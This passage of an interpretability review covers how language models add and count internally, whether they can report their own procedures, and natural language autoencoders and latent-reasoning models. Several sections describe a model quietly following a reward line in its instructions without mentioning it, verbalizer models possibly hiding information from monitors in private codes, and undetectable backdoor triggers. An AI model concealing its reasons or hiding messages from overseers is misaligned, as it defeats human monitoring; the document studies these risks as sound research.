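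The models combine several such circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, with a straight direction along which numbers increase. A point that moves along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix. On the circle of 100, consecutive numbers are 3.6° apart, so 36 is at 129.6° and 59 is at 212.4°. Adding these angles gives 342°, the position of 95, but 94 is so close that a little noise could produce the wrong answer. On the circle of ten, neighbouring numbers are well separated, but 85 and 95 are in the same place. Together, the two circles can identify 95, much as Haiku combines a rough estimate with the last digit.

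To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation for that number with an approximation of the activation for the right number, built only from the helix's nine components (two for each circle and one for the line). This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied the whole activation. An approximation that used nine powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.1.

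In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices, and the trigonometric formulas are their best guess. The evidence is weaker for Llama than for the other two models. A model that splits numbers into single digits would need another method to combine the digits.

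If this account is right, the inputs and the answer have names, but the step between them is a rotation. Researchers can describe it precisely, but only with angles and equations. It is less clear whether Haiku adds differently, because features for particular pairs of digits could be another way of describing positions on a circle. Researchers found this kind of double description when they studied how Haiku counts characters.

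### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. Haiku receives only a sequence of tokens of different lengths, so it can't see how much room is left the way someone typing can. It has to count the characters so far in the current line, work out the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. In one example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current one has 42 characters, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including a space and a full stop, but only eight are left, so Haiku starts a new line.

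Ten features track the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. The researchers averaged Haiku's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve (a one-dimensional manifold), and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among them. The ten features mark points along the curve, and the strengths of neighbouring features indicate where the count falls between those points.

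One reason a model represents a character count as a curve is that attention compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the count and the line width were plain numbers, their product would rise steadily as the line filled up, with no distinct change near the end. When they lie on a curve, attention can rotate one to line up with the other.

Suppose, to simplify, that each character adds 2° around a circle. A count of 42 is then at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. An attention head that turns the count by 16° lines the two up, so their cosine similarity is 1. At a count of 20, the same turn leaves them 44° apart, and the similarity is only 0.72. This head would respond most when eight characters are left, whatever the width of the line. Haiku has several heads that work like this, each with a different offset, and together they give a good estimate of the space remaining. The extra bends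 in the real curve help the model distinguish neighbouring counts.

Haiku estimates the number of characters since the last line break. In the first layer, several attention heads multiply the number of tokens since the break by about four, the average number of characters in a token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

The researchers confirmed that Haiku uses the curve by replacing the current count with another within the six dimensions, which changed whether Haiku started a new line. They also found that a probe looking for the count along a straight line could read it almost perfectly, even though Haiku stores it on a curve. Someone with only the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

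In the line-wrapping swap described earlier, a later Claude model gave the length of a line when asked, so at least that model can report the count. But its answer was only a number and didn't explain how the model had arrived at it.

Other quantities may be harder to describe. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* looked for similar curves in Gemma and Qwen models for four quantities, including indentation and the depth of nested brackets. Simple curves appeared when a model could work out the quantity from the token itself. When it had to combine information from different positions or extract it from the meaning, the representation had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The Haiku researchers warn that their geometric approach is time-consuming and works best when they already know which quantity to look for. Addition and line-breaking are favourable cases, so success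 with them does not show that most of a model's processing can be described.

### Asking models about procedures they have learned

Haiku's training data included many explanations of schoolbook addition, so it could easily give a plausible but wrong account of how it adds. A model might do better at explaining a procedure that is not in any textbook. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026), a forum post, Emil Ryd reports training two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to do four tasks without writing out any reasoning.

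| Task | What the model had to learn |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Put four to eight numbers in increasing order |
| Table lookup | Find the numbers for two Greek letters in one table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find the colour for the result in a second table |
| Hot Square Capture | Play a two-player game on a 4 × 4 board, in which a piece can capture only from certain squares |
| Chess | Give the first move of a puzzle's solution |

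The table lookup is particularly useful because it has a known hidden step, subtraction. If one letter stands for 17 and the other for 5, the model has to look up the colour for 12. The instructions never mentioned this step, and both tables changed with every example, so memorising them would not help.

Ryd asked the trained models to justify particular answers and, in separate conversations, to state the rules of every task except chess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the explanations. The models had improved at all four tasks, but except in sorting, they generally could not explain what they were doing. Instead they invented reasons, such as a false rule about the square between the two pieces in Hot Square Capture.

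Both models could sometimes explain sorting, but they may have been guessing, since increasing order is the obvious rule to try. Ryd found good evidence of guessing in a version of the table lookup that used addition. The trained models often stated the rule correctly, but they had guessed it about as often before any training.

Ryd also let the models write out their reasoning in Hot Square Capture and rewarded them for good moves. Both learned to play, but their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, kept writing that it did not know the rules. One commenter pointed out that the training did not reward it for writing that it knew them.

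Ryd mentions several other reasons for caution. The models learned the tasks very narrowly. After learning to sort whole lists, for example, they were noticeably worse at inserting one new number into a sorted list, so they may never have learned a general rule they could state. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to give coherent explanations at all, so some of their failures may have had nothing to do with access to their own reasoning.

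One commenter objected that the experiment covered only two small models and suspected that models trained to reason would do much better. Ryd replied that gpt-oss-20b is such a model. The commenter then withdrew the point and was more surprised by the results. Larger models may still do better, as another commenter expects.

A third objection was that a model may learn a rule as a habit and never connect it with the character it plays when it answers questions. A model trained to make risky choices can infer that its character likes risk, because its training text contains many people who do. But hardly anyone subtracts Greek letters to find a colour, so the model may have little reason to treat that rule as part of its character.

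### What models can report correctly

Models have done much better at reporting preferences. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 imaginary agents. As Macbeth, for example, a model chose between flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers had given each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, which the models never saw, and Macbeth always preferred the flat with the higher weighted total.

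The researchers inferred each model's weights from its later choices, then asked it in separate conversations how much each feature mattered. The correlation between the inferred and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense because the weights were random, and the original models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. After the models practiced reporting the weights for some agents, the correlations for the others rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This practice also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not trained into them.

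These results show that a model can report something about its decisions that it could not have read in the prompt, but not that it did so by introspection. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to make certain choices might also teach it to describe itself in a way that matches them.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that a very small change to a model's weights was enough to produce this kind of self-description. Adding a single vector to the activations reproduced nearly all of the trained behaviour. This fits the commenter's explanation, since adding a vector for "likes risk" affects both what a model chooses and how it describes itself. It is harder to see how adding one vector could make a model both carry out two lookups and a subtraction and describe doing so.

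Models can sometimes also report a planted thought, as Claude did with "lightning" in the experiment described earlier. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes similar tests on several older Claude models. When a concept was planted at the right layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 each detected and named it about 20% of the time. In one trial with a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a planted thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have given the concept away. It also called the thought "overly intense", which Lindsey warns may be an embellishment.

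*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions what such reports mean. If every trial is either normal or tampered with, a model could succeed just by noticing that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its activations unchanged. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models, which are not open to outsiders. Their objection applies more to detecting a planted thought than to naming it, because a model could not identify the thought as being about capital letters just by sensing that something was odd.

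### Reporting a result and explaining a method

The models succeeded at reporting a preference or a concept but failed at reporting a series of steps. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction for people, so it would not be unusual if Haiku could not say how it adds. Its mistake was to describe carrying a digit, which the researchers found no sign of.

We can't yet conclude that models can never explain their methods. GPT-4o is probably much larger than the models Ryd used, and it learned preferences in 100 different settings, whereas Ryd's models learned each task in a single narrow form. A better comparison would train the same large model on both kinds of task, with equal variety in each.

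For now, people can explain how these models add and count better than the models can. Training might narrow the gap. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models were trained to explain their behaviour, their explanations continued to match that behaviour as it changed, even though the explanations used in training stayed the same. But training a model to explain its method requires someone to judge whether the explanation is right, and Ryd notes that researchers usually have no reliable answer to check it against. They have a partial explanation of how a model adds 36 and 59, but it took a great deal of work to produce.

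## Translating a model's internal states into sentences

Single tokens could not name the steps Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Phrases could name them, and sentences could also explain how they fit together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) finds phrases by scoring multi-token names on how well they match an activation. To get full sentences, researchers at Anthropic have trained a model to write a short description of any activation it receives. These descriptions are easy to read but hard to check, since a fluent sentence can get the topic right even if the rest is wrong.

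### How a natural language autoencoder works

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers can't use correct examples to train a model to write descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) got around this by training a second model to turn each description back into an activation. If the result is close to the original activation, the description must have carried a lot of information about it. The two models together form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

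The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted where a word's embedding would normally go. It writes four or five short passages without access to the original text. The reconstructor receives only those passages. It has only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned formula converts the reconstructor's own activation at that layer into an estimate of the original activation.

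In each round of training, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor turns each description back into a vector. Descriptions that lead to a closer match earn a higher reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions it has just read. The researchers scale every activation to the same length, so only its direction matters. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

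FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

This reward does not require the text to be in English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore gave both models a "warm start". They showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and asked it which features a language model would be using to predict the next words. They paired these guesses with the real activations to make the first training examples. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style. The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

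### Testing the descriptions

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 ends the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of Claude's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether Claude was using this plan, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activation. This resembles a J-lens swap, except that the researchers make the change in English. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

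The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have pushed Claude towards writing it. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but Claude's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, Claude gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector.

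The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also offer a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the meaning of the edit, so Claude may react as it would to a prompt in which even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that this internal state affects Claude's choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards.

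Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether another model could use the descriptions to answer questions with known answers. Scores on five such tests rose as reconstruction improved, although on one, classifying texts, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a model given the original text instead would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that NLAs pick up information, but not that they reveal anything hidden. The section "Reading words from activations in safety audits" covers attempts to find what Claude had not written.

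### Invented details

One NLA description from the carrot poem included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives this as an example of a hallucination. The NLA's output for a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text referred to a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

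In both cases the theme was right but the detail was wrong, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found to be typical. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

The error rate stayed roughly flat with further training, even though deleting a true claim from a description generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The rate rose when Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models. They also examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the original text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims.

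These descriptions were still useful. Given only a description, another model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options about 97% to 99% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how this is possible. The text stated that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the performer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave several wrong names, including Tracy Ellzell, but a reader could still tell from them that the text was giving someone's real name.

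### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the text it came from expresses a positive sentiment. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes training one to answer open-ended questions about the instructions a model has received, answer yes/no questions about a text, and predict the words before or after the token that the activation came from.

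Researchers can ask an oracle about whatever interests them, whereas an NLA's description may not mention it. But the question also gives the oracle a hint. If researchers ask whether the model has identified a user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using any information from the activation. If an NLA's description mentions Russian, that is better evidence because no question suggested it.

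Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles with extra training and found that small changes in the wording of a question could shift scores by 10%. The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. When the researchers asked one about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, it gave an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable.

### Competition maths in a single forward pass

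A topic or a planned rhyme is easier to describe than a chain of reasoning. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (2026), a forum post, tested whether NLAs could show how a model solves a maths problem without writing anything down. It used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and about 900 competition problems. Two thirds of the problems were for American middle-school students and the rest were for Hungarian high-school students.

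Each model saw ten examples, then the problem repeated five times, and had to answer immediately. The NLA described the activation about two thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token before the answer. Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. A model that is only guessing has no reasoning to find, so the main analysis covers the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of these.

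Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded every description. They judged whether it showed the model's method and intermediate values, and whether these formed coherent reasoning that led to the answer. For wrong answers, they also looked for a mistake that explained the result. The grades were "absent", "spurious", "ambiguous", "lax" (reasonably clear despite some noise) and "strict".

A description could capture the method well and the values badly, or the reverse. When Gemma correctly answered that an octagon has 20 diagonals, the description contained the right formula, n(n − 3)/2, but not the intermediate numbers 5 and 40. Another problem asked how many bottles of water 12 scouts and 3 leaders need if each person needs 3. The description included the number of people, 15, and the answer, 45, but the only calculation it showed was "15 × 4 = 15".

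| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, anywhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something resembling a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
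| A hint of a mistake that could explain the answer | – | 6% | – | 3% |

Qwen's NLA was close to useless. The graders agreed almost perfectly on whether a description contained the answer, but much less on values and mistakes, so the lower rows of the table are less certain.

Some of the low scores may not be due to the NLAs. In a tentative test, simple probes predicted the first token of Gemma's answer from this layer no better than always guessing "1". Gemma may often not have computed an answer by this layer, and these models may do little interesting reasoning in a single pass.

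One of the best results came from a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The slope is the change in height divided by the change in horizontal position:

(9 − (−5)) / (6 − (−1)) = 14/7 = 2

Gemma answered 2. The description contained the formula for the slope and, among several possible endings, "14/7" and "2". It also included "1.5", which is wrong. The fraction 14/7 appears in neither the problem nor the answer, so it looks like a real intermediate step, similar to the 21 and 42 that the J-lens found in Claude. The formula also shows how the step leads to the answer, which those single numbers did not. The formula, 14/7 and 2 all appeared again when the researchers changed the example problems, and each showed up at several nearby layers.

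### Correcting an answer by editing the description

Another problem was to find the smallest positive whole number n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. Gemma answered 561, but the correct answer is 6, because 65 is 5 × 13 and 63 is 7 × 9.

The description mentioned "the smallest composite number which is a pseudoprime" and Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561, so Gemma seemed to be solving a more familiar problem instead. When the researchers changed the description to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours and added the resulting vector to the activation, Gemma answered 6.

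This is weaker evidence that the description had identified the mistake than it looks, because vectors made by editing the descriptions of *other* problems also corrected this answer 17% of the time. The post then compared the two kinds of vector on 65 problems that seemed suitable for such edits. A problem's own vector corrected 11 of them, and one from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Apparently, almost any disturbance of the activation is sometimes enough to make Gemma drop a wrong answer, and the right one may be the next most likely.

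J-lens swaps are less open to this objection because they usually aim for a particular wrong answer. For example, random disturbance would be very unlikely to make Claude say that a spider has six legs. The "reward" experiment used a random vector as its control, which is a weaker comparison than a vector made by editing the description of an unrelated prompt.

The description was also easy to guess. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out the likely mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three out of ten attempts when given the same information and asked to invent a description.

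### Reading or guessing?

A verbalizer is a complete language model, so it could recover the topic and the likely answer from the activation, then make up reasoning to connect them, which the post calls confabulation. This would explain why the descriptions of right answers looked more coherent, since it is easier to invent sensible reasoning for a right answer than for a wrong one. Even among descriptions that clearly predicted the model's answer, 27% were reasonably coherent when the answer was right, compared with one in 26 when it was wrong.

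The slope problem doesn't rule this out. Someone who knew only that the question was about a slope and the answer was 2 could hardly have guessed 14/7, but a verbalizer that had recovered the two points could have calculated it. Most descriptions gave only a vague idea of the problem, which is some evidence that the verbalizer hadn't recovered the points, though it may recover more than it writes down.

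Researchers could rule out confabulation by showing that the reconstructions are too accurate to be guesses. The post therefore compared each NLA with a baseline that always gave the same average direction. Across the maths problems, the baseline was closer to Qwen's activations than Qwen's NLA was, but the other two NLAs did better than the baseline. When the researchers varied the price in a problem about how many 24-cent cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar, the baseline did better than all three NLAs.

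An NLA can have an FVE of 0.7 and still fail this way, because FVE is measured on varied texts, whose activations differ greatly. The activations differ much less when only a can's price changes, and that difference can be smaller than the NLA's error. In the original problem, Gemma's description referred to dividing a dollar by 25 cents, and Llama's to dividing 166 by 4.

An NLA can have a larger error than a constant guess and still track differences between activations. Suppose three activations have the values 9, 10 and 11 and an NLA estimates 12, 13 and 14. The estimates track the differences perfectly but are all 3 too high, so always guessing 10 gives a smaller error. Gemma's NLA responded to the changes in price, Llama's responded weakly, and Qwen's apparently did not respond. Much of Qwen's error across different problems was also a constant offset of this kind.

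In the post's more direct test of the guessing hypothesis, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented descriptions from the problem statements without access to any activations. A single invented description usually led to a worse reconstruction than the verbalizer's description, but the best of ten led to one that was just as good. So the reconstruction score cannot show that the verbalizer read the reasoning from the activation.

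The clearest signs that descriptions were made up came from an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B. When the oracle was given the activations for the problem's text, it often wrote a convincing solution that led to the right answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong. Without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, Qwen correctly calculated that 128 students in teams of up to eight need 16 teams, but the oracle described dividing 32 people into four groups.

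### Starting from false guesses

Because the warm start trains the verbalizer on Claude's guesses, the verbalizer's descriptions may reflect Claude's ideas more than the activations. Researchers tested this by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately odd guesses.

Researchers first ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to everything, but stopped doing so entirely within the first 12% of the reinforcement training. The researchers then had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout its guesses. The share of descriptions that mentioned the city fell to 9% after 100 training steps and 0.6% after 200. The descriptions had a length limit, and praise for Carthage took up space without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

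In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to make false statements related to the text. For example, given a passage about Latin American textile art, Claude claimed the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

| | Normal guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
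| True claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

After training, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, though one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Training made the normal NLA less truthful. One likely reason false claims did so little harm to reconstruction is that they can still reveal the topic. For example, a reconstructor can learn that a mention of Portuguese fishing villages means the passage is about textiles. Another likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the passage's last word correctly even when told to lie, and that part of the description matters most for reconstruction.

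These results come from one small model, and another model judged the claims. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made considerably more accurate claims, with 64% of those about themes and 24% of those about details judged true. But its FVE was only 0.61, so a higher FVE does not mean more truthful descriptions.

### What a good reconstruction would prove

The post notes in a footnote that text can capture every activation in a trivial sense. A verbalizer could quote the original prompt word for word, and the reconstructor could be the original model, which would reproduce the activation exactly when run on that prompt. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not by itself show that anything in the model's processing resembles language.

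NLAs cannot take this shortcut completely, because their descriptions are under 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer. But a milder form of the problem remains. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description in which an internal state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the state from the words alone, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

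In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much individual claims matter to the reconstruction by changing 1,517 specific claims from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since a related check often missed a topic known to be in the activation. The reconstruction stayed accurate when the text was paraphrased but became much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, so it depended on the text's general meaning.

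*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used an NLA's own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The reconstructor picked the NLA's description over one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test treated the original description as true, but NLA descriptions contain many errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims.

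A pair of models could also hide information in the wording or order of the passages, where no human reader would notice it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the NLAs do not seem to rely on such hidden signals. Denamganaï found the same with paraphrases.

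Paraphrasing would not expose every private code, however. If the verbalizer always mentions a Korean king when the text is about tax records, a faithful paraphrase keeps the king, and the reconstructor can still infer the topic. Dingeto found codes of this general kind in all five standard runs of a small artificial experiment. False statements carried information that the verbalizer's own reconstructor could use, but a separately trained reconstructor could use little of it. Testing with a separately trained reconstructor would therefore be a useful check on any NLA.

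If an NLA's descriptions worked equally well after paraphrasing and with an independent reconstructor, that would show that ordinary sentences can carry enough information to identify an activation, but not that the model itself stores the information in anything like sentences.

A poor reconstruction is also weak evidence that something *cannot* be put into words. The remaining 20–40% of the variance may be missing because the verbalizer is weak or has too little space, and the reward ignores some useful information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing north, south, east and west. A description that narrows the choice to east or west rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor then guesses east, its squared error is 0 when the answer is east and 4 when it is west, an average of 2. If it guesses east with no description,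 the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description does not increase the reward even though it is informative.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward so that the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, which makes text that rules out possibilities useful. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61%, while usefulness stayed similar. Some of the confabulation therefore seems to come from the training method rather than from a limit on what words can express.

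Viswanath reported that an NLA named a planted concept that Llama-70B denied noticing. This is fairly believable because NLAs are most reliable on broad themes, and a single concept is closer to a theme than to a chain of reasoning. A model's method is harder to describe, partly because an NLA reads one activation at a time and cannot show how the model combines several, as it does when adding numbers by rotation.

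Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it. The researchers don't know whether an NLA would find it.

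## Models trained to reason in vectors instead of text

Claude's hidden steps may resemble words because everything Claude learns to do ends with it writing words. Researchers can test this with models that pass vectors from one reasoning step to the next and write only the answer. If words still turn up in those vectors, the need to write each step can't be the reason. The test is flawed, though, because most of the models in these studies first learned from written solutions.

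### How Coconut and CODI work

When an ordinary model writes a chain of thought, it turns the final vector of each forward pass into a token and uses that token's embedding as the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a model to skip the token and use the final vector itself as the next input. They called the method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After a fixed number of vectors, usually six, the model switches back to text and answers. Each vector takes one forward pass, so the model gets extra sequential steps without writing anything.

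The research by Fedorenko and others on the brain's language network, described earlier, partly motivated Hao and colleagues. They also argue that most words in a chain of thought only make it read smoothly.

The difficulty is training, since nobody knows what the vectors should contain. Coconut starts from written solutions and removes them one step at a time. Take a problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution for her total time is:

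10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

The model first learns to write all three equations. Then two vectors replace the first equation, and the model learns to write the remaining two equations. This continues until six vectors have replaced the whole solution. The training scores only the remaining text, so it doesn't require any vector to contain 30. But the model has to work out 30 somewhere to write "30 + 40 = 70", and a vector is a convenient place to store it.

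CODI, which Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, introduced, does without the gradual removal. A single model learns two tasks. As a teacher, it writes out the solution and then the answer. As a student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. In both cases the answer follows the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's activations at the colon towards the teacher's, in every layer. The quantity that training reduces is:

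total error = teacher's error + student's error + γ × (distance between their activations at the colon)

The weight γ sets how much the match counts. Shen and colleagues left the last equation out of the teacher's solutions because the teacher could otherwise have copied the answer from it, and the teacher's activations at the colon would have held less of the reasoning.

CODI, trained with GPT-2, solved 43.7% of the problems in GSM8k, a collection of school maths problems. A version that wrote out its steps solved 44.1%, and one that answered without writing any steps solved 19.1%. Hao and colleagues had reported 34.1% for Coconut with the same model.

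### The claim of parallel search

A model reasoning in text has to choose one token at each step. Hao and colleagues proposed that a vector could hold several possible next steps at once, and they designed a logic task called ProsQA to show this. Each problem lists facts about invented categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus" and "Every brimpus is a lempus", and asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The solver has to find a chain of facts from Tom to one of the two. A problem has about 36 facts, many of which lead nowhere, and the shortest correct chain has about four links.

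GPT-2 solved 97.0% of these problems with Coconut and 77.5% with written steps. To see what the vectors held, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model and made it write the next step. In a problem about Alex, the model divided its probability among four categories after one vector, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from one of the other three categories and not from "lempus". Hao and colleagues compared this to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one level at a time instead of following a single branch to its end.

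Other results in the same paper cast doubt on how much the vectors contributed. When Hao and colleagues kept the training schedule but replaced the vectors with pause tokens, which carry nothing forward from the previous step's final vector, accuracy was 96.6%. With neither vectors nor pause tokens, it was still 95.5%. Gradually removing the written steps had apparently taught GPT-2 to find the answer in a single forward pass.

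In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested this by ending the vector phase early. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. On ProsQA and an easier logic task, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it before they reached their final answer.

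The probabilities could look like a search even if the vectors were unnecessary. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that Coconut learns to continue half-finished written solutions during its training, so it produces plausible next steps when asked for the next step. If Hao and colleagues had asked for the final answer instead, they would probably have got it immediately.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found the same in four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the vectors lowered Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the final answer was already the highest-ranked category before the first vector, but when GPT-2 wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step ranked highest until the end. These results count against the claim that pretrained models search in parallel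 on this task.

### Reading a calculation from six vectors

The models do depend on their vectors for arithmetic, which gives researchers more to study. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026), removing the vectors reduced GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k from 35.7% to 7.7% when it was trained with Coconut, and from 41.8% to 25.6% when it was trained with CODI.

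Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded each vector with the logit lens and kept the ten highest-ranked tokens. For Carmen's puzzles, the Coconut version of GPT-2 gave this result:

| Position | Numbers near the top of the list | Matching part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | 3 and 10 | The numbers to multiply for the crosswords |
| Vector 2 | 30 | 10 × 3 |
| Vector 3 | None | – |
| Vector 4 | 5 and 8 | The numbers to multiply for the sudokus |
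| Vector 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 |
| Vector 6 | 30 | The crossword total again |
| Output after vector 6 | 70 | 30 + 40 |

Anyone who knows the problem can follow this, but the lists contain no multiplication signs, and the models rarely show which operation they are performing. As with the J-lens readouts of Claude's arithmetic, the reader can see the values in the vectors but has to work out the method.

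To check whether such cases were common, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches backwards from the answer. For 70, it looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then for 10 and 3 before the 30, and so on. The program counts a solution as found only if every step is present and the steps are in a possible order. It accepts several valid solutions to each problem.

| Solutions found | Coconut, GPT-2 | The other three models |
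|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all numbers must appear in the vectors | 65% | 8–17% |
| Right answers, numbers may also come from the question | 93% | 65–71% |

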